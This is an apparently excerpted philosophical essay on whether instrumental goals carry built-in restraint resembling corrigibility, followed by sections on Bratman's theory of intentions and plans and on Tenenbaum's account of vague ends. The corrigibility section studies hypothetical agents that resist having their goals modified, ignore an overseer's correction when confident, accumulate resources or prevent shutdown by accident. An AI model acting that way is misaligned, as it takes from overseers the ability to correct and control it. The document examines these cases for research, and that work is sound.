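Wentworth and Lorell claim that an instrumental goal carries implicit constraints against making the other subgoals of the same terminal goal much harder, as the paperclip maximiser's conditioned subgoals do. These constraints need not be absolute. If taking care cut his chance of getting the cocoa to 60 per cent, he should rush and risk the eggs.

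The second example is a chef who cares only about the long-term success of her restaurant. A customer orders a chocolate cake, so baking it becomes a means to that success. She doesn't know what the next customers will order, so she avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that other dishes might need. She also shares the kitchen with other chefs, so if she uses some of the eggs, she puts the rest back where the others expect to find them, or tells them where the eggs are.

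Most dishes need clean plates and empty counters. A chef who wanted only this one cake might grab as many of both as she could. The chef who wants the restaurant to succeed leaves them free for her colleagues, and wipes down a counter herself if she is the best person to do it.

### The likeness to corrigibility

Wentworth and Lorell think this behaviour resembles *corrigibility*, which means accepting correction and not obstructing the people who oversee you. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, proposed corrigibility as a research aim in 2014. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes the aim as an AI that reliably helps its programmers even though its goals are not yet quite right.

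In an earlier post, *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell compared corrigible systems to good tools, which have few side effects and let their users see what is happening and change course. A screwdriver that sprays flames out of the back is a bad tool to use in a wooden building. A drill that gives no feedback when the resistance suddenly rises will strip screws and crack wood. The considerate chef is like a good tool because she doesn't disrupt the rest of the kitchen and her colleagues can tell what she is doing.

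She also gives up instrumental goals easily. If the customer cancels the order, she stops baking, because the cake no longer helps the restaurant. But if someone tried to make her stop caring about the restaurant, she would have a reason to resist, since the restaurant would probably do worse without her efforts. *Simplifying Corrigibility* treats this resistance as the hard part. It argues that an AI that didn't resist modification, and wanted roughly what we want, would try to give itself the other properties of corrigibility, but the lack of resistance would not arise by itself.

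### Restraint towards one's own subgoals

The argument is strongest for a single agent with several subgoals. An expected utility maximiser judges an action by all its consequences, so damage to the rest of the plan already counts against the action. This protects the other subgoals only to the extent that they help the terminal goal. One reader gave the example of a head chef who closes the restaurant for several weeks of renovation. Nobody can cook during that time, but the restaurant may do better in the end.

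Commenters on the post identified two ways for an agent to protect the rest of its plan. It can check each action against the terminal goal, or it can limit itself to changes that are local and easy to reverse. The second method saves a lot of computation when the agent is pursuing many subgoals at once, since it would otherwise have to check every combination of actions. The agent can also use this method without consulting the terminal goal, which matters for what Wentworth and Lorell go on to propose.

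Another reader suggested that an AI running many robots could give everything an internal price. If an hour of oven time is worth 5 for the roast and 3 for the cake, the AI charges 5 for it and the cake waits. On this view, an instrumental goal is restrained because anything used to pursue it must be paid for. One author accepted the comparison and said that the hard constraints were mainly meant to illustrate the idea.

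People don't always manage such restraint within their own minds. In May 2026, readers discussed the problem under *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on whether we can define manipulation. One argued that a general intelligence has to split problems into subproblems, so it needs some way to stop the parts that solve them from interfering with one another. The essay's author replied with the example of a woman who has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater before going out. The hottest dryer setting would dry it in time but shrink it, and she avoids that setting because her wish to look nice stays at the back of her mind. The reader answered that people often get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the restraint comes from remembering the ultimate goal, which people do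 imperfectly.

### Restraint towards colleagues

The chef has similar reasons to help her colleagues, since a ruined soup hurts the restaurant as much as a ruined cake. But Max Harms, who has his own proposal for making AI corrigible, objected that this has little to do with instrumental goals, because any two agents that know they are working towards the same ends will want to coordinate and will make their actions easy for each other to follow.

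We can test this by varying the two factors separately. If two people both want the same cake for its own sake, each will tell the other where the eggs are. If two chefs bake cakes to help rival restaurants succeed, each may hide the eggs. The cake is a terminal goal for the first pair and an instrumental goal for the second, yet only the first pair cooperate. Harms's objection therefore seems correct. The chef is considerate because she and her colleagues share a terminal goal.

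Even a shared goal doesn't guarantee that she will accept correction. Suppose the head chef thinks the flour is bad and tells her to throw the cake away. After taking this opinion into account, she still thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the flour is bad. A good cake is worth 10 to the restaurant, and a sick customer costs it 50.

EU(serve the cake) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4  
EU(throw it away) = 0

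If nothing else is at stake, she serves it. A corrigible chef would throw it away, because the point of corrigibility is to let an overseer correct an agent that is confident and wrong. The chef does have some reason to obey, since a kitchen runs badly when everyone ignores the head chef. But she has to weigh that reason against her others, and she may misjudge it too.

### Restraint towards strangers

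Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. They hope that convergent instrumental goals can extend the chef's restraint beyond the kitchen. If nearly every project in a kitchen needs clean plates, counter space and money, a chef who avoids interfering with these won't interfere with most projects, whatever they are for. An AI that did the same throughout the world would rarely get in anyone's way.

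This would explain how an agent could avoid harming strangers without knowing what they want, but not why it would care to, because the internal prices include only harm to the goals the agent cares about. Suppose the chef has driven to another city to collect some fish, and can save the restaurant £20 by leaving her van across a side street. If this adds £50 to the cost of a colleague's delivery, the restaurant loses £30 overall, so she moves the van. If it costs a taxi driver £50, the restaurant still gains £20, so she leaves the van where it is.

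One author explained that the agent is supposed to act as though others were also working towards its terminal goal, which would mean treating strangers as colleagues. But a capable agent would know that the taxi driver is not working for the restaurant, so it would need some further reason to treat him as if he were.

Harms predicted that an agent serving only commonly useful subgoals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. He asked whether other people would get to spend the money in its pocket, and why it wouldn't learn to guard its resources from others. One of the authors replied that it would build batteries only in ways that didn't interfere with other plans, and would make them easy for others to use. This reply describes how an agent with the right constraints would behave, but Harms had asked why it would have them.

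This kind of restraint would also protect only common needs. One reader recalled a friend playing loud dance music in the middle of the night on a camping trip. The others thought it was harmless because nobody else was within hundreds of metres, but the reader worried about the squirrels and pigeons asleep in the trees. Someone else agreed, and added that the chefs' constraints do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches. This person still thought the idea might let us specify an AI's goals less precisely.

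Other readers pointed to war and law enforcement, where one side succeeds by blocking the other's plans. A bomb, for example, destroys whatever is near it, including things both sides need. Another reader said the argument fails once any agent is powerful enough to ignore everyone else. A restaurant chef depends on suppliers, customers and the police, so she often has selfish reasons to be polite to strangers. An AI that no longer depended on anyone would lose these reasons.

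### An agent with no terminal goal

Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether a mind needs a terminal goal at all. It must handle subgoals anyway, so perhaps its top-level goals could be of the same kind. Such an agent would avoid obstructing commonly useful subgoals, both its own and everyone else's.

One reader objected by drawing goals as points, with an arrow from each goal to every goal it serves. A terminal goal has no arrow leading out. If an agent has finitely many goals and none is terminal, following the arrows must eventually lead back to a goal already visited, so the network contains a loop. The reader's example was a video game in which you kill monsters to gain experience, and gain experience to get better at killing monsters. A human player probably does both for some other reason, such as a desire for achievement.

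Without anything else, the loop gives a maximiser no reason to act. Suppose killing monsters has a 90 per cent chance of bringing experience, experience has a 90 per cent chance of leading to more kills, and each is worth only what it leads to. Writing V for value:

V(kills) = 0.9 × V(experience)  
V(experience) = 0.9 × V(kills)

Substituting the second line into the first gives V(kills) = 0.81 × V(kills), which is true only if killing monsters is worth nothing. If both links were certain, any number would satisfy the equations, so they wouldn't determine what killing monsters is worth. More generally, an expected utility maximiser with no terminal goals gives every outcome the same utility, so it has no reason to prefer any action to any other.

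The agent that Wentworth and Lorell describe, by contrast, would prefer outcomes in which it had not obstructed other people's plans. If it wants this for no further reason, then leaving others unobstructed is its terminal goal. That may be a good goal to give an AI, but the AI's restraint would then come from this terminal goal rather than from having only instrumental goals.

A more promising version is an agent that takes its ultimate goals from someone else. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* says that a tool's user has to decide what to want and which parts of the problem to hand over to the tool. In the kitchen, the user would be the restaurant's owner, and Harms complained that the proposal had left her out. He asked whether the agent would serve the nearest person, everyone together or something else.

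The owner also matters for practical reasons. One critic thought that constraints alone would be either too easy to get round or so strict that the agent could hardly do anything. An agent with an owner can act freely in ordinary cases and ask before doing something unusually hard to reverse.

### Work since the proposal

The post ended with a plan for theoretical and experimental research. Researchers would split a class of problems into subproblems, write out the implicit constraints and look for general patterns. They might also train an AI to work alongside many copies of itself on a wide range of tasks, and see whether it learned considerate instrumental goals. Nobody appears to have published a formal result or an experiment testing the proposal since then.

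*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* groups the proposal with attempts to make an AI limit its impact on the world, and objects that these can't separate good advice from manipulation. The owner may close her restaurant whether an AI truthfully warns her that the kitchen is unsafe or lies to her about it. Either way, the effect on everyone's plans is large, so a rule against large effects that forbids the lie would also forbid the warning.

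*Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* (2026) suggests replacing the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals with a spectrum. A mind that can't do something directly may start a separate process to work on it, but it usually does better if that process isn't completely free to act. On this view, restraint comes from the supervision of a subgoal, which fits the examples better than the idea that instrumental goals are friendlier than terminal ones. The chef stops baking when the order changes because a larger plan still controls what she does.

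Researchers have made more formal progress by building deference into an agent's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates safety from task performance and proves that the safety terms take priority even when the agent has learned them only approximately. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals that accept updates at any time and reports experiments with them. It warns that an agent that accepts updates could still do serious damage before anyone asks for one, or prevent its own shutdown by accident. Similarly, a chef who would stop as soon as the owner told her to could still start a fire before then. Such an agent would therefore also need some of the care that Wentworth and Lorell describe.

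## The two bombers: intended means and partial plans

Whatever an agent does to reach a goal also has effects that don't serve that goal. The chef leaves her van across a side street to save the restaurant money, and the taxi driver's loss is a side effect. An expected utility maximiser weighs side effects the same way as means, by how they change the utility of the outcome. People usually treat the two differently. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) examined this difference in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* with two imaginary pilots.

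Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, because killing the children will terrify the population and so weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, which will also weaken the enemy. He knows the bombing will destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. After much worry, he has concluded that the military gain outweighs the children's deaths. On the ordinary view, Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means, while Strategic Bomber only foresees them.

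Philosophers often use the pilots to discuss the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that knowingly causing a harm as a side effect is sometimes permissible when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. In a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman says he is mainly interested in the psychology behind this doctrine, not in the doctrine itself.

### The same numbers for both pilots

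Suppose both pilots would drop the same bomb in the same place, destroying both buildings. Both put the chance of victory at 0.6 with the raid and 0.3 without it, give victory a utility of 100, and subtract 20 if the children die.

EU(bomb) = 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40  
EU(don't bomb) = 0.3 × 100 = 30

Both pilots drop the bomb. The formula contains only actions and outcomes, which are the same for both, so it can't show that only one of them intends the deaths. The deaths subtract 20 from the utility whether they are a means or a side effect.

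In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman describes three roles of intentions. They pose problems, because someone who intends an end has to work out how to achieve it. They rule out conflicting options. They also guide conduct, so someone who intends to hit a target and learns that it has moved will normally change her aim.

All three roles distinguish the two pilots. Terror Bomber has to find out when the school is full, whereas Strategic Bomber doesn't need to work out how to make sure the children die. If their commander suggests a reconnaissance flight that would frighten the town into evacuating the school, Terror Bomber rules it out because it conflicts with his plan, but Strategic Bomber can agree to it. If the children move to a church across the river on the morning of the raid, Terror Bomber changes course for the church, while Strategic Bomber still heads for the plant.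 Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, built these three roles into a formal theory in which an agent need not intend every side effect it foresees.

### What if the pilots agree about everything?

A decision theorist can explain much of this by the pilots' beliefs about causes. If Terror Bomber thinks only the deaths would help win the war, and Strategic Bomber thinks only the loss of the plant would, they will disagree about the value of the same raid when the school is empty.

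| | Terror Bomber | Strategic Bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Raid with the children in school | 40 | 40 |
| Raid with the school empty | 30 | 60 |

The children's presence makes the raid worth 10 more to Terror Bomber and 20 less to Strategic Bomber, so only Terror Bomber has a reason to follow them to the church. Adding an event between the action and the outcome lets us distinguish the two pilots, just as it let us assign a value to clearing the sister's infection.

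But the pilots may have the same beliefs. In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci considers two pilots who both think that killing the children would weaken the enemy and that destroying the plant would too. Di Nucci suggests that their intentions may differ because each simply picks one of the two methods, as someone might pick between two identical tins of soup. If so, Terror Bomber is at fault for setting out to kill children when he could have set out to destroy the plant, and we don't need the doctrine of double effect to explain why he seems worse. If the pilots' beliefs differ, Strategic Bomber might have acted just like Terror Bomber if he had shared Terror Bomber's beliefs.

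This argument is about the morality of the raid, so the pilots could still differ psychologically. Suppose both think that either effect would raise the chance of victory to 0.6, and that both together would raise it no further. Once the children have moved, bombing the plant is worth 60 and bombing the church is worth 40. A maximiser that recalculated would bomb the plant, whatever it had planned. But if Terror Bomber sticks to his plan without recalculating, he will bomb the church. Two agents with the same beliefs and utilities can therefore act differently because they have made different plans.

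Strategic Bomber takes the deaths into account when he decides. Rozeboom (2015) reports in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* that Bratman thinks we should choose between whole scenarios, including their side effects, but may intend only part of the one we choose. A personal policy, such as never aiming to kill children, can keep us from intending the rest. Rozeboom objects that people without such a policy can also foresee a side effect without intending it. He suggests that Strategic Bomber, while still deliberating, already has a conditional intention to bomb the plant in order to weaken the enemy, if he decides to bomb it. From the start, this intention includes the goal of weakening the enemy but not the deaths.

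### The man at the pump

An action can also serve several purposes at once. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man pumping water into the tank of a house. Someone has poisoned the water, and the man knows that it will kill the leaders of a murderous regime who live there. Anscombe argued that moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the household are four descriptions of one action. If asked why, he can say that he is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the household.

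In these circumstances, moving his arm up and down is the same action as working the pump, not an earlier event that causes the pumping. Finding the car keys, by contrast, comes before driving. The pump also clicks as he works it, but the clicking isn't an answer to any of these questions, so it isn't one of his purposes.

In another version, the man knows about the poison but only wants his wages. Anscombe thought that this man fills the tank intentionally but does not poison the household intentionally. Bratman uses "intentionally" differently, allowing that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally but denying that he intends to kill them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intentional action from the intention with which someone acts and from intentions for the future. Bratman starts with intentions for the future, which he treats as parts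 of larger plans.

### Building a house

Suppose a woman decides in January to build a house by Christmas. Her plan has several levels, and she fills in the lower ones as the work gets closer.

| Level | What she plans | When she has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whole project | Build a house by Christmas | January |
| First subplan | Lay foundations in May, then build the walls and roof | January |
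| Second subplan, for the foundations | Dig trenches in April and pour concrete on 4 May | March |
| Third subplan, for the concrete | Order a mixer lorry and widen the gate to let it in | April |

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, describe two ways a plan can be *partial*. It can leave some periods of time unplanned, or it can include an end without yet including the means. The woman doesn't need to choose bathroom tiles in January. She may not know what will be in the shops by autumn, so a detailed choice might waste effort.

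But she can't leave gaps in her plan for ever. *Means-end coherence* requires her to intend the means she believes necessary to what she intends. Suppose it is 3 May, the lorry is coming tomorrow morning, and she knows she has to widen the gate today. If she still intends to pour the concrete but doesn't intend to widen the gate, her plan is incoherent. She can fix this by getting to work on the gate or by giving up on pouring the concrete tomorrow.

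The requirement applies only to means that an agent will not take unless she intends to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dentist who can't remove a tooth without causing pain. She has to intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain, because it will occur anyway. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez, 2020) discusses a case from Frances Kamm in which a doctor gives a patient morphine to relieve pain, knowing that the necessary dose will kill her. The doctor also wants to admit someone else, and the only way to free a bed is for a patient to die. The death is a side effect of the first plan and a necessary means in the second, but the doctor can rationally carry out both without intending it.

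The woman's plans should also be *consistent* with one another and with what she believes. If her sister is getting married abroad on 4 May, she can't plan both to attend the wedding and to supervise the concrete that day. Partial plans make consistency easier. If she plans to spend all her savings on the walls, she can't also plan to pay the roofers from her savings. But she can still plan to have a roof, and decide later whether to borrow the money.

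Even consistency has apparent exceptions. Bratman imagined a video game in which a player with two guns wins by hitting either of two targets. Hitting one ends the game, so he can't hit both, but he improves his chances by shooting at both. Some philosophers conclude that he can rationally intend to hit each one. Núñez suggests a weaker rule that would allow this. It forbids intending a second end if you believe that *intending* it would prevent the first. The player can follow this rule because he isn't sure he will hit what he aims at.

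### When to reconsider

A plan is useful only if it is fairly stable. Suppose the woman has decided on brick walls, and the price of timber then falls. If she reconsidered, she would switch to timber and be £500 better off. But going through the drawings and the timetable again would take a week of work, which she values at £800, so she would do better not to reconsider.

She can't work this out precisely each time, because she would have to do much of the reconsidering to find out whether it was worthwhile. Bratman thinks that people mostly rely on habits, which are reasonable if they serve them well enough in the long run. She should reconsider if doing so is obviously worth the trouble, as it would be if she learned that the plot floods every winter.

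The 1988 paper on plans proposes a similar arrangement for machines. A filter removes options that conflict with existing plans, and an override lets a few of them through for consideration. If the override is too sensitive, the plans save no effort, but if it is not sensitive enough, the machine misses dangers and opportunities. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani suggests reconsidering whenever a conflicting option scores well enough on something very easy to check. For example, the woman might look again at timber only if the advertised price fell by half.

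A maximiser with unlimited computing power could instead follow Savage's proverb "Look before you leap" and choose a complete *policy* at the start. The policy would specify which walls to build at each possible price of timber, how to get the concrete in if the gate was too narrow, and what to do if the lorry broke down. The maximiser would have no gaps to fill later and would not need to reconsider the policy when prices changed.

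But as Savage noted, nobody could plan even a picnic this thoroughly. The woman's plan covers only the course of events she expects, and she deals with most surprises when they happen.

### Can an intention create a reason?

Means-end coherence is hard to explain by saying that intending an end gives us a reason to take the means, because we could then create a reason to do something just by deciding to do it. Philosophers call this problem *bootstrapping*. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, gives the example of someone who decides, for no good reason, to rotate the square tiles in his bathroom by 90 degrees. He would have to tear them up, turn them and stick them down again, and the floor would be no better for it. If his decision gave him a reason for each step, he would have a reason to do the whole pointless job. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental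 Rationality*, uses the example of a would-be murderer, who cannot give himself a reason to poison someone just by making the death his goal.

An expected utility maximiser doesn't have this problem, because deciding to turn the tiles does not raise the utility of turned tiles. Yet a person who intends an end and ignores the means seems irrational, even if the end is worthless. Bratman answers that intentions give us only *framework reasons*. These determine which questions we need to answer and which options we consider, but the reasons for and against those options come from our desires and beliefs. Framework reasons matter because planning helps us satisfy our rational desires overall.

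John Broome answers that rationality forbids intending an end while not intending the necessary means. The murderer can comply by giving up the murder, but Raz points out that he can also comply by buying the poison. Raz argues that if the murderer has a reason to avoid this combination, he has some reason to do either, and so some reason to buy the poison.

On another view, the reasons for a means come from whatever makes the end worthwhile, regardless of what anyone intends. This explains why the murderer has no reason to buy poison, but choices between good ends are a problem for it. White imagines having a free afternoon and wanting either to visit a friend north of the river or to see an exhibition south of it. The visit is worthwhile and requires crossing the river, but crossing would be a waste of time if he intends to see the exhibition.

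Niko Kolodny and John Brunero answer that intentions matter as evidence. If White intends to see the exhibition, he probably won't visit his friend even if he crosses the river, so he has little reason to cross. White objects that this brings back a milder form of bootstrapping. Suppose the visit is worth 10 and the exhibition 8, but he has unwisely settled on the exhibition. If he thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that he would see his friend after crossing, then crossing is worth only 1, and his bad choice has made it look reasonable to go south.

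The Bellman equation gives a different answer, 10, because it values being north of the river by the utility still to come if he acts well from then on. The first answer was based on a prediction of what he would actually do. The two answers agree for a maximiser that can rely on itself to choose well later, but people often can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book but probably wouldn't write the review if he accepted the commission. Philosophers disagree about whether he should accept.

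White proposes that we have reasons to take a means *for the sake of* a worthwhile end, rather than simply to take it. He has a reason to cross the river as part of visiting his friend, but no reason to cross it and then turn round.

### Is there a separate kind of rationality?

Raz concludes, more radically, that instrumental rationality is not a distinct kind of rationality. He first separates our reasons from our ends. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career, and feeding her two-year-old child is not one of her ends. She still has a reason to buy food, because she has a reason to feed the child. If we have good enough reason to do something, we have reason to make it possible, whether or not we have adopted it as an end.

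Raz still has to explain why ignoring the means seems irrational. He imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows that she has to make an offer, and has no intention of ever making one. He thinks something has gone wrong with her ability to respond to what she sees as reasons. Dithering and constantly changing one's mind are failures of the same general ability. On his view, the fault lies in how she functions, so it does not follow that she has a reason to make an offer.

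Raz accepts that ends can make a difference. Buying a rare stamp may be pointless for most people but worthwhile for someone who has chosen to collect stamps. He thinks such goals activate reasons we already had in conditional form, which is why a goal can't make a murder worthwhile.

Raz's account of reasons depends on some ends being worth pursuing and others not, whereas expected utility theory takes an agent's utilities as given. The paperclip maximiser has no reason in Raz's sense to buy steel unless paperclips are worth having. But it would still be malfunctioning if it wanted as many paperclips as possible and never did anything to get them.

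### Who needs plans?

A decision theorist might say that partial plans are only shortcuts for agents with limited time and computing power. Bratman and colleagues accept much of this. They say an agent with unlimited resources could perhaps work out the best action at every moment. Real agents need time to calculate, and the world may change before they finish. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* goes further, arguing that a realistic agent can use expected values to evaluate plans but can't aim to find the best one.

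Faster computers might therefore make some planning unnecessary. Cariani agrees that a machine doesn't need a separate filter if considering every option takes little enough computation. But he doubts that this will be the case for open-ended tasks, such as finishing a half-written script or deciding when to change the subject of a conversation.

Bratman thinks we need plans partly because our resources are limited and partly to coordinate with other people and with our future selves. If a friend rarely changes her mind about lunch, we will be more willing to arrange lunch with her and to go out of our way to get there. Similarly, someone starting to write a book can justify the early sacrifices more easily if she knows she won't abandon it at the first excuse.

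The decision theorist can put some of this in the formula, since a maximiser can assign negative utility to letting people down. But sometimes an agent gains by being committed to an action that will bring no benefit when the time comes. Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill but won't kill you. In the version that Bratman discusses, a machine also checks whether you are capable of going through with it, and you get the money, or don't, before it is time to drink. By then, drinking can only make you ill. A maximiser that works backwards from the afternoon will see that it would not drink, so it can't form the intention and doesn't get the money.

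Edward McClennen argued that you should be a "resolute chooser", who forms the intention and then drinks the toxin, because a policy of keeping to such plans benefits you. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes a related view from David Gauthier, who thought it could be rational to keep a commitment if doing so leaves you better off than if you had made no commitment. Bratman disagrees in the case of people, arguing that someone who can see in the afternoon that drinking would be silly should not drink just because a habit of keeping to plans is generally useful.

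He is more sympathetic to resolute choice in a machine. Its designers could select whichever rule for reconsidering plans works best in the long run, even if the rule sometimes makes the machine keep a plan it would do better to change. A person has to justify both the rule and the particular action to herself, but the designers only have to justify the rule.

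## The unfinished cake: projects without a precise end point

Someone who plans to build a house by Christmas can work out roughly when she has to start. Many projects have no such deadline and no exact standard for completion. In *Precis of rational powers in action*, Sergio Tenenbaum (2023) argues that all human projects are like this, and that expected utility theory can't accommodate them.

Tenenbaum's main example in *Rational Powers in Action III* is a man baking a cake, who turns on the oven, whips the eggs, stops to listen to the radio and then measures the flour. He can't listen while he works because the mixer is noisy. Listening does nothing for the cake, but he is still baking a cake while he listens. If a friend rings to ask for help moving house, the man will say he is busy. He can't listen for ever, because the whipped eggs will turn to mush or he will have to leave for work.

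But he has never decided exactly how good the cake must be, or how soon it must be ready. No single extra millisecond of radio seems to turn an acceptable cake into an unacceptable one, so at every moment he would rather hear a little more. If he always follows this preference, he will never bake the cake, even though he would much rather have the cake than spend the whole day listening.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman find the same structure in writing a book. A writer has to work on it over many sessions, but she could skip any one session and still finish. She would often rather do something else, because a single session is so unlikely to matter. But if she did something else every time, there would be no book, and she would rather work at every opportunity than never write it.

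One Sunday at four o'clock, the writer thinks of reading another newspaper article but goes back to her desk. Once the book is finished, she can see that reading the article would have made no difference. She still has no reason to regret working, because no exact set of sessions was necessary. Buying milk on the way home is different because, unlike writing the book, it has a definite last chance. If she passes seven shops that sell milk, she can skip any of the first six, but if she skips them all she has to stop at the seventh.

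### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn published a sharper version of the problem in 1990. A woman wears a device that can give her a constant electric shock. It starts at zero, and she can turn it up one setting at a time but never down. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's version, she gets $100,000 for each turn. Neighbouring settings feel the same or very nearly the same to her, but the highest ones are agony, and she must wear the device for a very long time.

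Each turn seems worth taking, since she gains a large sum for a difference in pain that she can barely notice. Yet if she takes every turn, she will end up in unbearable pain, and would gladly give back all the money to return to zero. Write a₀ for setting zero with no money, a₁ for the first setting with $100,000, and so on up to the last setting, aₙ. If ≻ means "she prefers this to", her preferences are:

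a₁ ≻ a₀, a₂ ≻ a₁, … , aₙ ≻ aₙ₋₁, but a₀ ≻ aₙ

These preferences form a cycle. A utility function would have to give a₁ a higher number than a₀, a₂ a higher number than a₁, and so on up to aₙ, and give a₀ a higher number than aₙ. So a₀ would need a higher number than itself. No utility function can represent these preferences, and the representation theorems don't apply to her.

A decision theorist can answer that she is irrational, because her preferences violate transitivity. Tenenbaum and Raffman think this only restates the puzzle. Most people would accept $100,000 for a slight increase in pain, and most would refuse any sum for a life of agony. Neither attitude seems irrational, but continuing to the last setting plainly does.

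### Permissions and requirements

Tenenbaum calls his account the *extended theory of rationality*. He starts from actions that take time, such as baking, whereas decision theorists start from preferences at a moment. These actions have *indeterminate ends*, which don't fully specify in advance what would count as achieving them. His main principle, an old one, is that a rational agent pursues sufficient means to her ends. If she finds that she can't achieve all her ends together, she has to revise or give up at least one, but the theory doesn't specify which one.

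The baker *may* therefore go back to the flour even when he would prefer to keep listening to the radio, since otherwise he could never finish. He *must* also go back often enough to end up with an acceptable cake, though not at any particular moment.

He can therefore be irrational over the whole afternoon even though he is rational at every moment of it. Each time he goes on listening, he does something he is free to do. But if he still wants a cake and it is now clearly too late to bake one, he has failed to take the means to his end.

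The self-torturer has two such ends, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. The pain-related end allows her to stop at any setting, but the financial one rules out stopping too soon. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, she is rational if she stops anywhere that is acceptable for both ends. Bratman would have her plan to stop at, say, setting 25 and keep to the plan. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what would be irrational about stopping at 26, with another $100,000 and a level of pain she still finds acceptable.

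### When "good enough" is the aim

*Satisficing* means choosing an option because it is good enough, even though a better one is available. Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, gives the example of buying a pair of shoes in the second shop he visits, although Toronto has dozens more. A maximiser can easily explain this. Visiting more shops would take time and make him miss coffee with a friend, so he accepts less than the best shoes to have the best afternoon overall.

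A woman selling her house may accept $150,000 to avoid months of anxious waiting for a higher offer. But if a single buyer let her choose between $150,000 and $160,000, taking the smaller sum because it was good enough would be absurd. In ordinary cases, then, satisficing seems to make sense only because looking for the best option has some drawback.

Tenenbaum thinks that when ends are indeterminate, satisficing is an ideal, not a shortcut for reasoners with limited abilities. The baker can always listen to the radio for another millisecond, so no combination of radio and cake is best, and more time to calculate would not help him find one. Even a perfect reasoner with the same ends could aim only for enough radio and a good enough cake.

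Tenenbaum argues that all our ends are vague in this way, because actions take time and we don't settle every relevant feature of success beforehand. In one of his examples, Mary wants to run a marathon, but she has not decided which one, how fast she must run it or how many minutes she must train. Tenenbaum himself wants to read novels and do his job properly, but he has no view on whether reading 3,182 novels and barely doing his job would be better than reading 3,181 and doing it slightly better. He argues that a theory of how to pursue ends shouldn't dictate what they are, so if decision theorists can tolerate someone who would rather destroy a university than scratch a finger, they should also tolerate someone whose ends are vague.

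The claim that *all* ends are indeterminate may be too strong. Winning a game of chess, for example, has exact conditions. Tenenbaum could answer that the player also cares about not spending too long on the game, and has no exact idea of how long is too long. That would make her ends indeterminate as a whole, but winning would still have exact conditions. In *Acting and satisficing* he wrote more cautiously that all or nearly all our ends are indeterminate, which is enough for his argument.

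### The maximiser's reply

A maximiser can hold that another minute of radio does make a difference. Suppose an acceptable cake is worth 200 to the baker and each minute of radio is worth 1. After *t* minutes of radio, his chance of still producing an acceptable cake is 1 − (t/100)².

EU(t) = t + 200 × (1 − (t/100)²)

| Minutes of radio | Chance of an acceptable cake | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
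| 0 | 1 | 200 |
| 25 | 0.9375 | 212.5 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 200 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

Expected utility is highest at 25 minutes of radio. The first minute lowers the chance of a cake by only 0.0001, which reduces expected utility by 0.02. The twenty-sixth lowers it by 0.0051, which reduces expected utility by 1.02, slightly more than the minute of listening adds. According to this reply, the baker has mistaken a small loss for no loss and has not noticed that the loss grows with each extra minute.

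The right moment to stop seems so hard to identify because missing it slightly makes little difference. If he stops after 20 minutes or after 30, his expected utility is 212, which is less than the maximum by only the equivalent of half a minute of radio.

But a man with a vague end may not have any such curve. The formula treats whether the cake is acceptable as a fact he is uncertain about. That is reasonable if he doesn't know how soon the eggs will collapse. If he knows exactly what cake he will get and still can't say whether it would be acceptable, there may be no fact for the probability to describe.

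The maximiser could drop the word "acceptable" and give each possible cake its own utility, a little lower if the cake is flatter or later. This produces a curve again, but only if the baker ranks the cakes this way. Tenenbaum grants that a decision theorist with enough time could get a complete ranking from the baker by asking about many gambles, but he thinks this would establish little. The baker might be making up his answers as he went along, and then the curve would not explain what he had been doing before anyone asked.

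### Hidden pain and identical cigarettes

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy proposed a similar reply for the self-torturer. In their version, she tries the settings in various orders during a trial period and describes how each one feels. Since the first and last settings feel very different, her descriptions must change somewhere in between. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time. For the next setting, the figures might be 96 and 4 per cent. She should treat this as evidence that the second setting hurts more, even if she can't feel the difference when she turns the dial. If she counts these small increases, she will reach a point where the next one isn't worth $100,000.

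Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that such differences must exist. If she couldn't tell any two neighbouring settings apart even by comparing each with a third, she couldn't tell the first setting from the last. But they object that she may care only about how she feels now, not about how she would describe it on other occasions. They also offer a case with no hidden increase.

Many smokers think that no amount of pleasure from smoking could make up for the disease it often causes, but that the next cigarette is worth its tiny risk. Suppose each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent risk of cancer. An expected utility maximiser then faces the same choice each time, so unless he is exactly indifferent, he must smoke either every cigarette or none.

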